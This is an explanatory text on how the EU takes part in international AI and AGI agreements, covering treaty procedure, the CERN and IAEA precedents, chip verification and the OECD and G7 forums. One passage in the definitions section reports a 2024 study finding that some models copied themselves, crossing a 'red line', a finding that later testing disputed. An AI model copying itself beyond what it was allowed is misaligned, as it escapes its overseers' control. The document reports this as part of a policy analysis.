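# The European Union and international agreements on AGI

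## What AGI means in official texts, and who can commit the European Union

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and a model trained in one country can soon be used in every other. The European Union (EU), a union of 27 states with shared institutions and a large body of common law-making, has therefore sought international rules in addition to its own AI Act, a 2024 regulation. It has done so through the G7, the United Nations, summits, partnerships with single countries, and one treaty, the AI convention of the Council of Europe (a separate human-rights organisation with more members than the EU).

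The legal force of these texts depends on how they define AGI and on who has the power to sign for the EU.

### The terms in use

No binding international text defines AGI, and official texts rarely use the term. Diplomats prefer "frontier model", which means one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones overtake it.

EU law has its own category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The AI Act puts such a model in the stricter systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) points out that this figure is only a proxy, since it measures the computation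 used in training rather than what the model can do. A model above the threshold may be well behind the leading models a year or two later. The Act is also a law about products on the EU market, while some of the most capable models stay inside the companies that made them.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose meetings the EU takes part in, addressed its 2023 code of conduct to developers of "advanced AI systems". The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems outside the military and does not treat the most powerful ones as a separate class. A 2026 joint appeal from Finland and Norway, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, comes closest to the idea of AGI. Its backers want an institution that could, in a phrase Bello quotes, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability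 at which stronger safeguards or consultations should begin.

There is no agreement yet on where such thresholds lie. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties, each company sets its own risk tiers, which are to be "defined in terms of model capabilities". Companies also change their thresholds. Bello recounts that Anthropic, an American developer, acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met the literal wording of its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though the company did not think the model posed the risk behind it; in May the company rewrote the threshold. Testers can also disagree about the same model. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves, but Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had.

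### The dispute over "super intelligence"

In September 2026 the United States government changed its term for AI and began asking others to follow. On 22 September President Donald Trump announced that the country would rename AI "super intelligence", and dismissed international control of the technology as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). An executive order issued on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), obliges federal agencies to use the new term, or "SI", in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

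The definition of "Super Intelligence" is oddly broad. It covers "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" as existing US law defines that term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that law, which applies to machine-based systems that pursue goals set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and software that scores loan applications both fit this description. Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. That period ended in late November, and on 6 December Giella was still quoting the existing definition.

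The US government began promoting the term abroad within weeks. At the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, the US Treasury's Erin Browne said promoting it was a priority. The United States also hoped to use its 2026 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to spread the term, according to 金融界's *美国推动全球“AI”改口“SI”，谋求写入国际货币基金组织声明* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. American officials wanted "super intelligence" in the statement of the IMF's steering committee. The statement released on 17 October refers instead to "advanced intelligence technologies" and uses neither "super intelligence" nor "artificial intelligence". The Saudi finance minister, who chairs the committee, said all members had agreed to the language, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*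 (2026). All EU countries are IMF members, so their governments accepted a statement that refers to the technology without calling it "artificial intelligence".

Bello objects that a word for every AI system can no longer mark the threshold above which systems need closer checks. "Superintelligence" already had a narrower meaning. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses it for AI "smarter than humans across the board", which Bello says current systems have not yet reached. If a treaty placed duties on "super intelligence" in the American sense, it would cover spam filters as well as the most dangerous models, and governments would either reject it or weaken the duties until even simple systems could meet them.

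This is right about the word, but negotiators could write a number of operations or a test result into a treaty, whatever they called the technology. American usage is not settled either. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near real superintelligence. But for now, a European diplomat who proposes special rules for superintelligence must first explain that they do not cover all AI.

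### Who acts for the Union abroad

The European Commission, the EU's executive, represents the Union in most outside dealings, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. The Council, where ministers of the 27 governments meet, decides the Union's position under guidelines from the European Council of national leaders. The High Representative speaks for the Union in foreign and security policy, supported by its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service. The European Parliament does not negotiate, but it can refuse many treaties. Under the principle of conferral, the member states keep all powers they have not given to the Union.

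For a binding agreement these bodies follow Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), here in the version that the European Union (2020) consolidated:

1. The Commission recommends opening talks. If the subject is wholly or mainly foreign and security policy, the High Representative does so instead. The Council then authorises the talks and names the negotiator. This is the mandate, and the Council may attach directives to it.
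2. The negotiator bargains with the other parties, in consultation with a special committee if the Council has set one up. Parliament has a right to full information at every stage.
3. On the negotiator's proposal, the Council authorises signature. It can also let the agreement apply provisionally before it enters into force.
4. Parliament votes on whether to consent, if the agreement falls into one of several listed classes. These include agreements that create a cooperation body, weigh heavily on the budget or cover fields where Parliament legislates on an equal footing with the Council. In other cases Parliament only gives an opinion, and agreements purely on foreign and security policy need neither.
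5. The Council concludes the agreement, which is the EU's equivalent of ratification. From its entry into force the agreement binds both the EU's institutions and its member states.

The Council normally decides by qualified majority, a vote that counts both states and their populations, so a single government cannot usually block a treaty. It needs unanimity when the treaty covers a subject on which internal EU decisions require unanimity. Any member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether a planned agreement complies with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it does not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its treaties.

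### When common rules displace national treaties

Member states remain sovereign and sign hundreds of treaties of their own, but under Article 3(2) TFEU only the Union may conclude an international agreement in three situations: when an EU law provides for the agreement, when the Union needs it to use its internal powers, and when it might affect common EU rules or change their scope. The third situation matters most for AI. If one member state promised the United States lighter testing of American models than the AI Act required in all 27, companies in that country would face conflicting obligations, so only the Union may make such a promise.

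Lawyers consider who can commit the Union in a set order. In an opinion on the trade agreement with Singapore (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2016), the Advocate General, who advises the judges, looked first at the fields that the treaties expressly reserve to the Union, then at the exclusive powers implied under Article 3(2), and last at the powers that the Union and the states share. The Union's power becomes exclusive when common rules already cover most of the area, even if the overlap is not perfect.

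The AI Act already regulates much about commercial models, so the Union would probably negotiate any international commitments on testing them and reporting accidents. The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes. Member states also have a strong position there, because Article 4(2) of the consolidated Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2016) makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The treaty does not define national security, which makes frontier models hard to classify. A model that can find flaws in banking software is both a product on the single market and a concern for the intelligence services. The Commission can demand documents about it under the AI Act, but it cannot promise to share with another country what a French or Dutch intelligence agency knows.

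Article 3(2) does not cover political declarations, because a government that endorses one does not conclude a legal agreement. Finland could therefore launch an appeal with Norway, which is not an EU member, without asking the EU for a mandate. Finland would still be bound by the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3), under which member states must not endanger the Union's objectives.

### The Commission's signature on texts that bind nobody

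The Commission has less freedom than a member state here, as a dispute over a Swiss financial contribution showed. Switzerland had agreed to help fund poorer EU members but would not sign a binding treaty, so the parties used a memorandum. When Croatia joined the EU, the Council asked the Commission to discuss a further contribution. The Commission settled on 45 million Swiss francs and, in November 2013, signed for the Union without going back to the Council for approval. The Council sued, and ten member states intervened on its side.

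Both institutions accepted that the text was non-binding and that Article 218 did not apply. The Commission argued that it was only representing abroad a position that the Council had already taken. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Council v Commission* (2016), case C-660/13. It held that signing an agreement with a non-EU country, "irrespective of whether or not that agreement is binding", requires weighing the Union's interests, which is policy-making and belongs to the Council. A mandate to negotiate does not authorise the Commission to sign, because the final text is unknown when talks begin. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new one replaced it, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland.

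The ruling's reach is less certain. The Council of the European Union's lawyers read it broadly in *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), a note to the member states' ambassadors. In their view, the Council must explicitly approve both the opening of talks and the signature. They apply this to multilateral as well as bilateral texts, to the High Representative as well as the Commission, and to texts that an institution signs in its own name if the content involves the Union. But the lawyers work for the side that won, and the judges were considering a single bilateral text that included a sum of money. The Commission has backed the Finnish and Norwegian call, which would have required the Council's approval on the broad reading. On a narrow one, an appeal that only urges others to act might not count as an agreement.

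### What each kind of instrument binds a party to do

| Instrument | What a party takes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Public support for stated aims, with no legal duty | The Finnish and Norwegian call of 2026 |
| Recommendation of an international organisation | A political promise to try to apply it | The OECD's AI recommendation of 2019 |
| Digital partnership | Regular talks and joint projects, which either side can let lapse | The EU's partnership with Japan |
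| Technical standard | Nothing by itself; duties arise when a law or contract refers to it | ISO's standard for managing AI |
| Treaty | Legal duties for the parties once it is in force for them | The Council of Europe's convention |

Most existing texts belong in the upper rows. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) collects 13 AI documents issued between 2018 and 2025 by the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies), the G20, the UN, its cultural agency UNESCO and the Council of Europe. The collection consists mainly of non-binding instruments such as guidelines. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, for example, is backed by 193 countries but binds none of them. Such texts can still influence later ones, as when the G20 based its AI principles on the OECD's.

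Even a treaty usually binds only governments, and a state has to write its rules into law before they apply to a developer in California or Hangzhou. By contrast, an EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly to companies on the EU market without needing national legislation, as Golpayegani and colleagues stress. If the EU joined a treaty on frontier models, it could apply much of the treaty through this existing law.

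### A worked example: a treaty on frontier models

If governments turned the Finnish and Norwegian idea into a binding treaty, each party would report models above a capability threshold, admit inspectors and attend emergency meetings when a developer crossed that threshold.

Lawyers would first compare the draft treaty with the AI Act. Provisions on reporting and testing commercial models would affect the Act's common rules, so only the Union could agree to those parts. If the treaty also covered military models or the exchange of intelligence, the member states would have to join in their own right, each under its own constitution. This is called a mixed agreement, and it is slower because a single national parliament can hold up its country's part. The treaty would also need a clause allowing organisations like the EU to join, since many treaties are open only to states.

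The Commission would then ask the Council for a mandate. If the treaty were based on single-market law, the Council could approve it by qualified majority. If it were mainly about defence, the High Representative would make the request instead, and the Council would have to be unanimous. Once the Council had authorised signature, the text would go to Parliament, which would have to consent because the treaty would cover the same field as the AI Act, a law Parliament and the Council passed jointly. The new institution might well be a second reason for requiring consent. A government with doubts could meanwhile ask the Court whether the inspections respected the states' responsibility for national security. After Parliament's vote, the Council would conclude the agreement.

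The EU would still have internal decisions to make after joining. Some conventions let existing parties object when a new country applies, and *Navigating Art. 218 TFEU* identifies doubts about how the EU's procedure, particularly the Council's voting rules, fits that arrangement. The question would become pressing if the United States or China stayed out at first and applied later. Thresholds would also need revising as models improved. Article 218 allows the Council to authorise the negotiator in advance to accept changes that a treaty body adopts, on conditions that the Council sets. If the treaty had no such simplified procedure, an amendment to the threshold would have to go back through signature, Parliament and conclusion, and models might have improved again by then.

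## Earlier European models: joint research, shared inspection and data rules, 1954 to 2019

Proposals for an international AI institution usually borrow from something Europeans already run. Supporters of joint research cite CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Supporters of inspection cite the nuclear checks that Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, shares with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA verifies that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Data protection is a less obvious model, but the EU has persuaded other countries to change their rules in that field.

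### CERN and the plans for a "CERN for AI"

Twelve states founded CERN under a convention that came into force in September 1954. Few European countries could have paid alone for the accelerators that physicists wanted, so the members share the cost. They contribute in proportion to their national income, on a scale that CERN's council revises every three years. Each member has one vote in the council, however much it pays. The convention limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and related work.

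It also says that CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The physicist John Ellis, in a chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), writes that CERN has always applied the rule against military work strictly. It works with some institutes that also do military research, but only with their civilian researchers, and only if a fence across the campus separates them from the military ones. Ellis thinks this distance from the military did much to make CERN a global centre, which now attracts some 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries.

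The phrase "CERN for AI" has meant several things. In April 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers used it for a service that would give academics more computing power and data. Critics said the plan was too narrow and too spread out, and lacked a concrete budget, according to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'* (2024). That July the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN", but gave few details, according to The Next Web (2024).

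The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes a much larger laboratory. Its *AI Preparedness* calls for a jointly governed institution that would train its own models, do safety research and bring in partners such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. The argument for pooling resources is cost, as it was for the physicists. CFG estimates that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which would take the largest training runs past a billion dollars by 2027. Its *CERN for AI* concludes that no single European actor can afford to compete.

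The EU has so far funded something looser than a single research centre like CERN. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres, under a €30 billion plan. Only about €1 billion of that was committed, and the chips would still be American, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). The computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens had warned against such substitutes in February. Their *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), published by CESAER, an association of technical universities, calls for one centre with long-term public money and objects to diluting or repackaging the CERN idea.

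Cost is also the main objection. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of independent experts finished in September, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models because a successful European one would be very expensive. CERN never had this problem in the same form, since no company was competing with it to find the Higgs boson.

A European AI laboratory could not adopt CERN's rule on open results either. Criminals and hostile armies can do little with a published particle measurement, but publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, lets anyone run the model and remove its safeguards. CFG lists security among the four most critical elements of its design. The laboratory could copy CERN's budget formula and voting rules, but it would have to keep its best models secure and would struggle to stay as far from the military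 as CERN has.

The most ambitious version of a "CERN for AI" would give one international facility the exclusive right to do AGI research. Akash Wasil points out in Lawfare that governments would then have to detect unauthorised AGI projects everywhere else. This version would therefore also need an inspectorate.

### How Euratom and the IAEA divide the work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges each party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, meaning checks on its nuclear material. Euratom had already been inspecting plants in its member states for about a decade. Five of those states signed the NPT in 1969 but said they would not ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. After seven rounds of talks, seven states, Euratom and the IAEA signed one in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium,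 Denmark* (1973), usually known as INFCIRC/193, sets out the terms.

Euratom inspects, and the IAEA verifies what the agreement calls the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards", partly with its own measurements. The system relies on bookkeeping. The operator of a fuel plant records everything that enters and leaves, and reports it to Euratom. Euratom checks the reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a list of changes every month. The operator also measures the material in the plant from time to time. If the books show 1,050 kilograms of uranium but the operator measures 1,047, the three-kilogram difference is called "material unaccounted for". It may be due to theft or only to measurement error, so the IAEA has to state how accurate it thinks the figure is.

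The agreement also weights material by how useful it would be in a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one "effective kilogram". For uranium in which the readily fissile isotopes make up 1% or more (its enrichment), the rule is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment².

A hundred kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4% therefore counts as 0.16 effective kilograms, and the same weight enriched to 90% counts as 81.

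Inspectors then check the accounting records against what is in the plant. They check seals on reactors that operators open about once a year, look at camera footage and take samples, above all in plants where the material flows as a liquid or gas and is easiest to divert. *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an explanation by Fischer that the IAEA published in 1973, describes a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. As long as Euratom picks its samples at random, the IAEA can test duplicates of some of them and vouch for the rest with much less work. IAEA inspectors simply observe Euratom inspectors at work where that is enough.

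The states kept a good deal of protection. Euratom can object to individual inspectors, and the IAEA must guard commercial secrets. The IAEA can study the most sensitive plant designs on Euratom's premises without taking copies away. A state may withdraw material for a military use other than explosives if it first tells the IAEA and agrees on the arrangements with it. When the IAEA cannot verify that nothing has gone to weapons, its board can report this to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot force a state to comply.

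### From joint teams to the New Partnership Approach

The two inspectorates were to avoid unnecessary duplication under the agreement, but for years they failed to. At some plants IAEA staff observed Euratom's inspectors, and at others the two worked in joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union* (Thorstensen and Chitumbo, 1995) gives figures from inside the IAEA. A single plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel took up 650 person-days of IAEA inspectors' time. In 1990 the agencies together probably took more than 600 samples when about half as many would have been enough. They were also developing separate video systems.

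In April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom agreed on a New Partnership Approach. It replaced the observers and joint teams with "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each agency could still reach its own conclusions. The two agencies began to share laboratories, instruments and training, and cameras replaced some visits. At one German fuel plant the IAEA's effort fell from 450 inspector-days a year to 65. Across the states concerned it fell from about 3,000 to about 1,200, partly because two large plants closed.

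Blix told the IAEA's board that members would accept a genuine partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The agency had to have all the necessary information and draw its own conclusions. This requirement is probably the most useful detail for AI. The AI Office could play Euratom's part by examining developers that sell in the EU, while a global body checked its findings. American or Chinese officials would have little reason to trust those findings unless the global body could also examine the developers itself.

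However, the seven states of 1973 had no nuclear weapons. Britain and France, which did, have separate safeguards agreements, according to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation. The NPT does not require the recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. In AI, the United States and China are in that position, and they are the states that most need inspecting.

### What inspectors would count in AI

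Chips are the closest match for uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both have civil and military uses, need a lot of capital, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, a European link in that chain, makes machines that Taiwan's TSMC needs to produce the most advanced chips.

Several proposals copy IAEA practice closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have inspectors count the chips in a data centre, check their unique identifiers against a list and jointly watch the gates. It rates the counting as highly feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) would add the IAEA's checks on building design, to prevent anyone from hiding a room of undeclared chips, and infrared satellite images, to find secret sites.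 However, chips give off no radiation, so radiation detectors at borders will not find smuggled ones.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, is less optimistic about counting chips. She looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools, and rated the feasibility of an inventory of data-centre hardware as "low" for now because no organisation has the authority to demand one. The two ratings are compatible, because counting chips is technically easy but inspectors still need access. The tool she rated most feasible was a public database of news, patents, shipping records and model releases, similar to one the IAEA uses. Researchers could build it without any government's permission.

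Counting chips does not show what they are used for, so some proposals would monitor the calculations themselves. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets its technical body restrict the speed of connections between chips, so that they could run existing models but not train large new ones. The draft cites the IAEA's more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals as evidence that monitoring on this scale is possible. Companies could still misreport their work. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations. Running a model and training one are also less distinct than the draft requires, because much modern training consists of having a model produce answers and then rewarding the good ones.

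Nuclear accounting is least suited to model weights, although they are what a thief would want. It works because a kilogram taken from a plant is missing from that plant's stock. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the accounts would not reveal the theft.

### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "the world may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The best argument for the idea is the agency's record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency's overlapping checks with exposing undeclared nuclear work in Iran and false declarations by North Korea, since a state that deceives one check is likely to fail another. But an Iranian opposition group had revealed the enrichment site at Natanz before inspectors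 went there, and North Korea still built a bomb.

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. That is true of plutonium and enriched uranium, but only partly true of chips. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. AI models are also software that companies profit from distributing.

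This is a strong argument against trying to keep AI in a few hands permanently, but a weaker one against inspecting the largest data centres, which still need huge numbers of advanced chips in one place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many use it as much for warnings as for models to copy. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. By one account in the review, the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and each gained from stopping further spread. The United States and China have not reached that point on AI.

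Slow agreement on inspection rules is also a problem, because a capability threshold can go out of date in one or two years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours an International AI Agency but notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model text on inspections.

CFG thinks Europe could act as a broker between the rival powers by supplying hardware tracking and tamper-evident logs that both could trust. But by CFG's figure, Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute, so nearly everything inspectors would need to check is elsewhere.

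### Convention 108 and the recognition of other countries' rules

Data protection rules spread through national law, without an international inspectorate. In January 1981 the Council of Europe opened for signature Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on personal data. A state that joins must write the convention's principles into its own law, including fair collection, stated purposes and a person's right to see and correct their records. In return, other parties may not normally block data transfers to it on privacy grounds alone, and their authorities help one another with cases. Countries outside Europe can join by invitation, as Uruguay did in 2013, followed by others including Senegal, Mexico and Argentina. The United States and China have not joined. The EU could not join because the original text admitted only states, which a protocol of 2018 was meant to correct.

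The EU's own instrument is the adequacy decision, which lets personal data move freely from the Union to another country. The Commission first examines that country's privacy law, the independence of its regulator and the access its police and intelligence services have to data. It also consults the EU's data protection authorities and needs the approval of a committee of member states. The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the foreign protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but need not be identical. The Commission must keep reviewing the decision and can withdraw it.

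Japan became the first country to exchange adequacy decisions with the EU, in which each side accepts that the other protects personal data well enough. The Commission had found gaps in Japanese law. For example, people had no right to see records that a company would delete within six months, and sexual orientation and trade-union membership did not count as sensitive data. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission closed the gaps with binding rules that applied only to data from Europe. The rules also restricted how companies could pass that data on to other countries. The Japanese government gave written assurances about access to the data by police and security agencies, and the regulator agreed to handle complaints from Europeans.

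On 23 January 2019 the Commission declared Japan's data protection adequate, and the Japanese regulator recognised Europe's on the same day. These were two separate decisions that each side could withdraw, so the EU did not need the treaty procedure of Article 218. A year later Japan amended its general data protection law and dropped the six-month exception for everyone. Japan had its own reasons for reform, but the change gave Japanese citizens a right that Japan had first granted to Europeans.

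Under a similar arrangement for AI, the AI Office and Japan's AI safety institute might accept each other's safety tests. If the Japanese tests left out a risk that EU law covers, a supplementary rule could add it for models sold in Europe. Horowitz and Kahn make the best case for this approach, though they write about standards, not privacy. They want AI governance to follow bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinate the safe use of widely available technology without depending on control of a scarce material. CFG would similarly promote the EU's Code of Practice as a global baseline, which would give regulators a common text for comparison.

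Europe and Japan each had a privacy law to compare with the other's, but Krawec observes that formal standards for verifying AI development do not yet exist, and that verification only really works where they do. Without shared standards, two institutes could both pass a model and mean quite different things by it.

National security is another weak point. The Court of Justice struck down the EU's data arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, both times largely because of American surveillance. Any recognition of American tests on frontier models would involve the agencies that carried out that surveillance. Mistakes would also be harder to reverse, because the Commission can stop data transfers by withdrawing an adequacy decision, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

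## The first AI forums: the OECD, the transatlantic council and the G7, 2018 to 2025

European governments began seeking common AI terms and standards with other countries in 2018, when hardly any officials were worried about AGI. They did most of this work in the OECD, in a council with the United States and in the G7, and every resulting text was voluntary.

### The OECD's principles and its definition of AI

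In May 2018 an OECD committee decided to bring together experts on trustworthy AI. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. On 22 May 2019 ministers adopted a text based on their work, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which was the first AI standard agreed between governments. Under its five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results, work safely and securely, and have someone accountable for it. The text also makes five recommendations to governments, on research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation.

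The EU is not a member of the OECD, although 22 of the OECD's 38 members are EU countries, so the Union has to adhere to OECD texts separately. When the OECD revised the principles in 2024, the Commission first asked the Council to approve the Union's adherence, much as the Court of Justice had required in the dispute over the Swiss contribution. The Commission sent its note on 19 April and the member states' experts examined the text on 23 April without reservations, according to the Council of the EU's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By the OECD's count in *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, endorsed the revised principles.

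The 2024 revision added passages on disinformation, deliberate misuse and the environment. It also addressed loss of control in general terms, stating that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The text does not explain how to do this with a system more capable than its operators.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect than its principles. The OECD changed the definition in November 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. *Defining AI Systems* (Karathanasis, 2023) compares the old and new wording with the version that the European Parliament had adopted in June.

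| | OECD, 2019 | Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| How it works | Not specified | Not specified | "infers" from input | "infers" from input |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same | Adds "content" | Adds "content" |
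| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Change after release | Not specified | Not specified | "adaptiveness" | "adaptiveness" |

The EU AI Act deliberately adopted the OECD's new definition almost word for word, since under the Act's *Recital 12* the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. The definition covers only software that "infers", so it includes a spam filter that has learned from examples but not a tax calculator that only applies rules written by officials.

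Parliament may also have influenced the OECD. It used "explicit or implicit" and "physical" five months before the OECD did, and the OECD gives "alignment with other international processes" as one reason for replacing "real" with "physical". But members of Parliament may have known what the OECD's experts were drafting, so the dates do not prove who borrowed from whom.

According to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN also use its definition of AI. The American law behind Trump's "super intelligence" order has nearly the same wording as the OECD's 2019 text. This is a success for common terminology but a limited one for AGI, because the definition covers all AI and has no separate category for the most capable models.

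### Two proposals for a scientific panel

In December 2018, while the OECD's experts were still meeting, France and Canada announced an International Panel on AI. It started in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with the EU and the United States among its founding members. Its expert working groups ran projects and published reports on subjects such as responsible AI, data and the future of work. The partnership did not become a standing body that tells governments how dangerous the newest models are.

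In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members of the Global Partnership on AI announced that they would join forces with the OECD, an event the Council of the EU lists in *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*. The OECD's staff now support the partnership, which has kept its name. The OECD reports that the partnership's ministers have since prioritised tracking AI policies, measuring computing capacity and analysing AI agents.

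By then Commission president von der Leyen had revived the idea of a panel, telling the European Parliament in September 2023 that AI needed a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments. Her *2023 State of the Union Address* cited a warning signed by hundreds of AI developers and academics that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The panel was to cover benefits as well as risks and help countries coordinate a fast response. She also wanted "minimum global standards" for the safe and ethical use of AI.

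The climate panel is an imperfect precedent for AI. A full IPCC assessment takes five years or more, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced. Climate scientists can also work from public measurements, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. That may be why von der Leyen wanted technology companies "around the table" with scientists and independent experts. Including the companies would make it easier to get information, but they would be assessing their own products.

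The speech did not lead to a panel run by the EU. Governments commissioned a scientific report at the Bletchley summit that November, and the UN later created its own panel.

### What the transatlantic council promised and delivered

The EU and the United States set up their Trade and Technology Council in June 2021. Senior ministers and commissioners met about twice a year, beginning in Pittsburgh that September, to discuss matters from microchips to electric lorries. The council's main product on AI was the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* of December 2022.

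The two sides did not agree on regulation. The EU was writing a law, while the United States had a voluntary risk framework. They acknowledged in the roadmap that they might differ over who should assess risks and over the "balance between regulatory and voluntary measures". They still hoped to share technical work, such as tests of a model's reliability. If both accepted the same test, a developer could run it once and use the result to comply with European law and to follow the American framework.

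Even this modest plan needed the member states' approval. The Commission sent them the draft statement and roadmap for endorsement under an agreed procedure for non-binding texts, as the Council of the EU's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows.

The roadmap is dated 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It already noted that the "emergent capabilities of large deep learning systems" made testing harder. Six months later, at a meeting in Luleå, Sweden, the two sides decided to focus more on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president, also announced there a voluntary code of conduct for companies, to bridge the years before new laws applied. A draft would come "within the next weeks", according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary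 AI code within weeks* (2023). The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, spoke of codes "open to all like-minded countries", according to Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct*.

The council's official statement from the same day, *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), does not mention the code in its section on AI. According to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*, the plan was to present the code to G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal. The G7 had begun its own talks on AI that month, and the code seems to have been absorbed into those talks.

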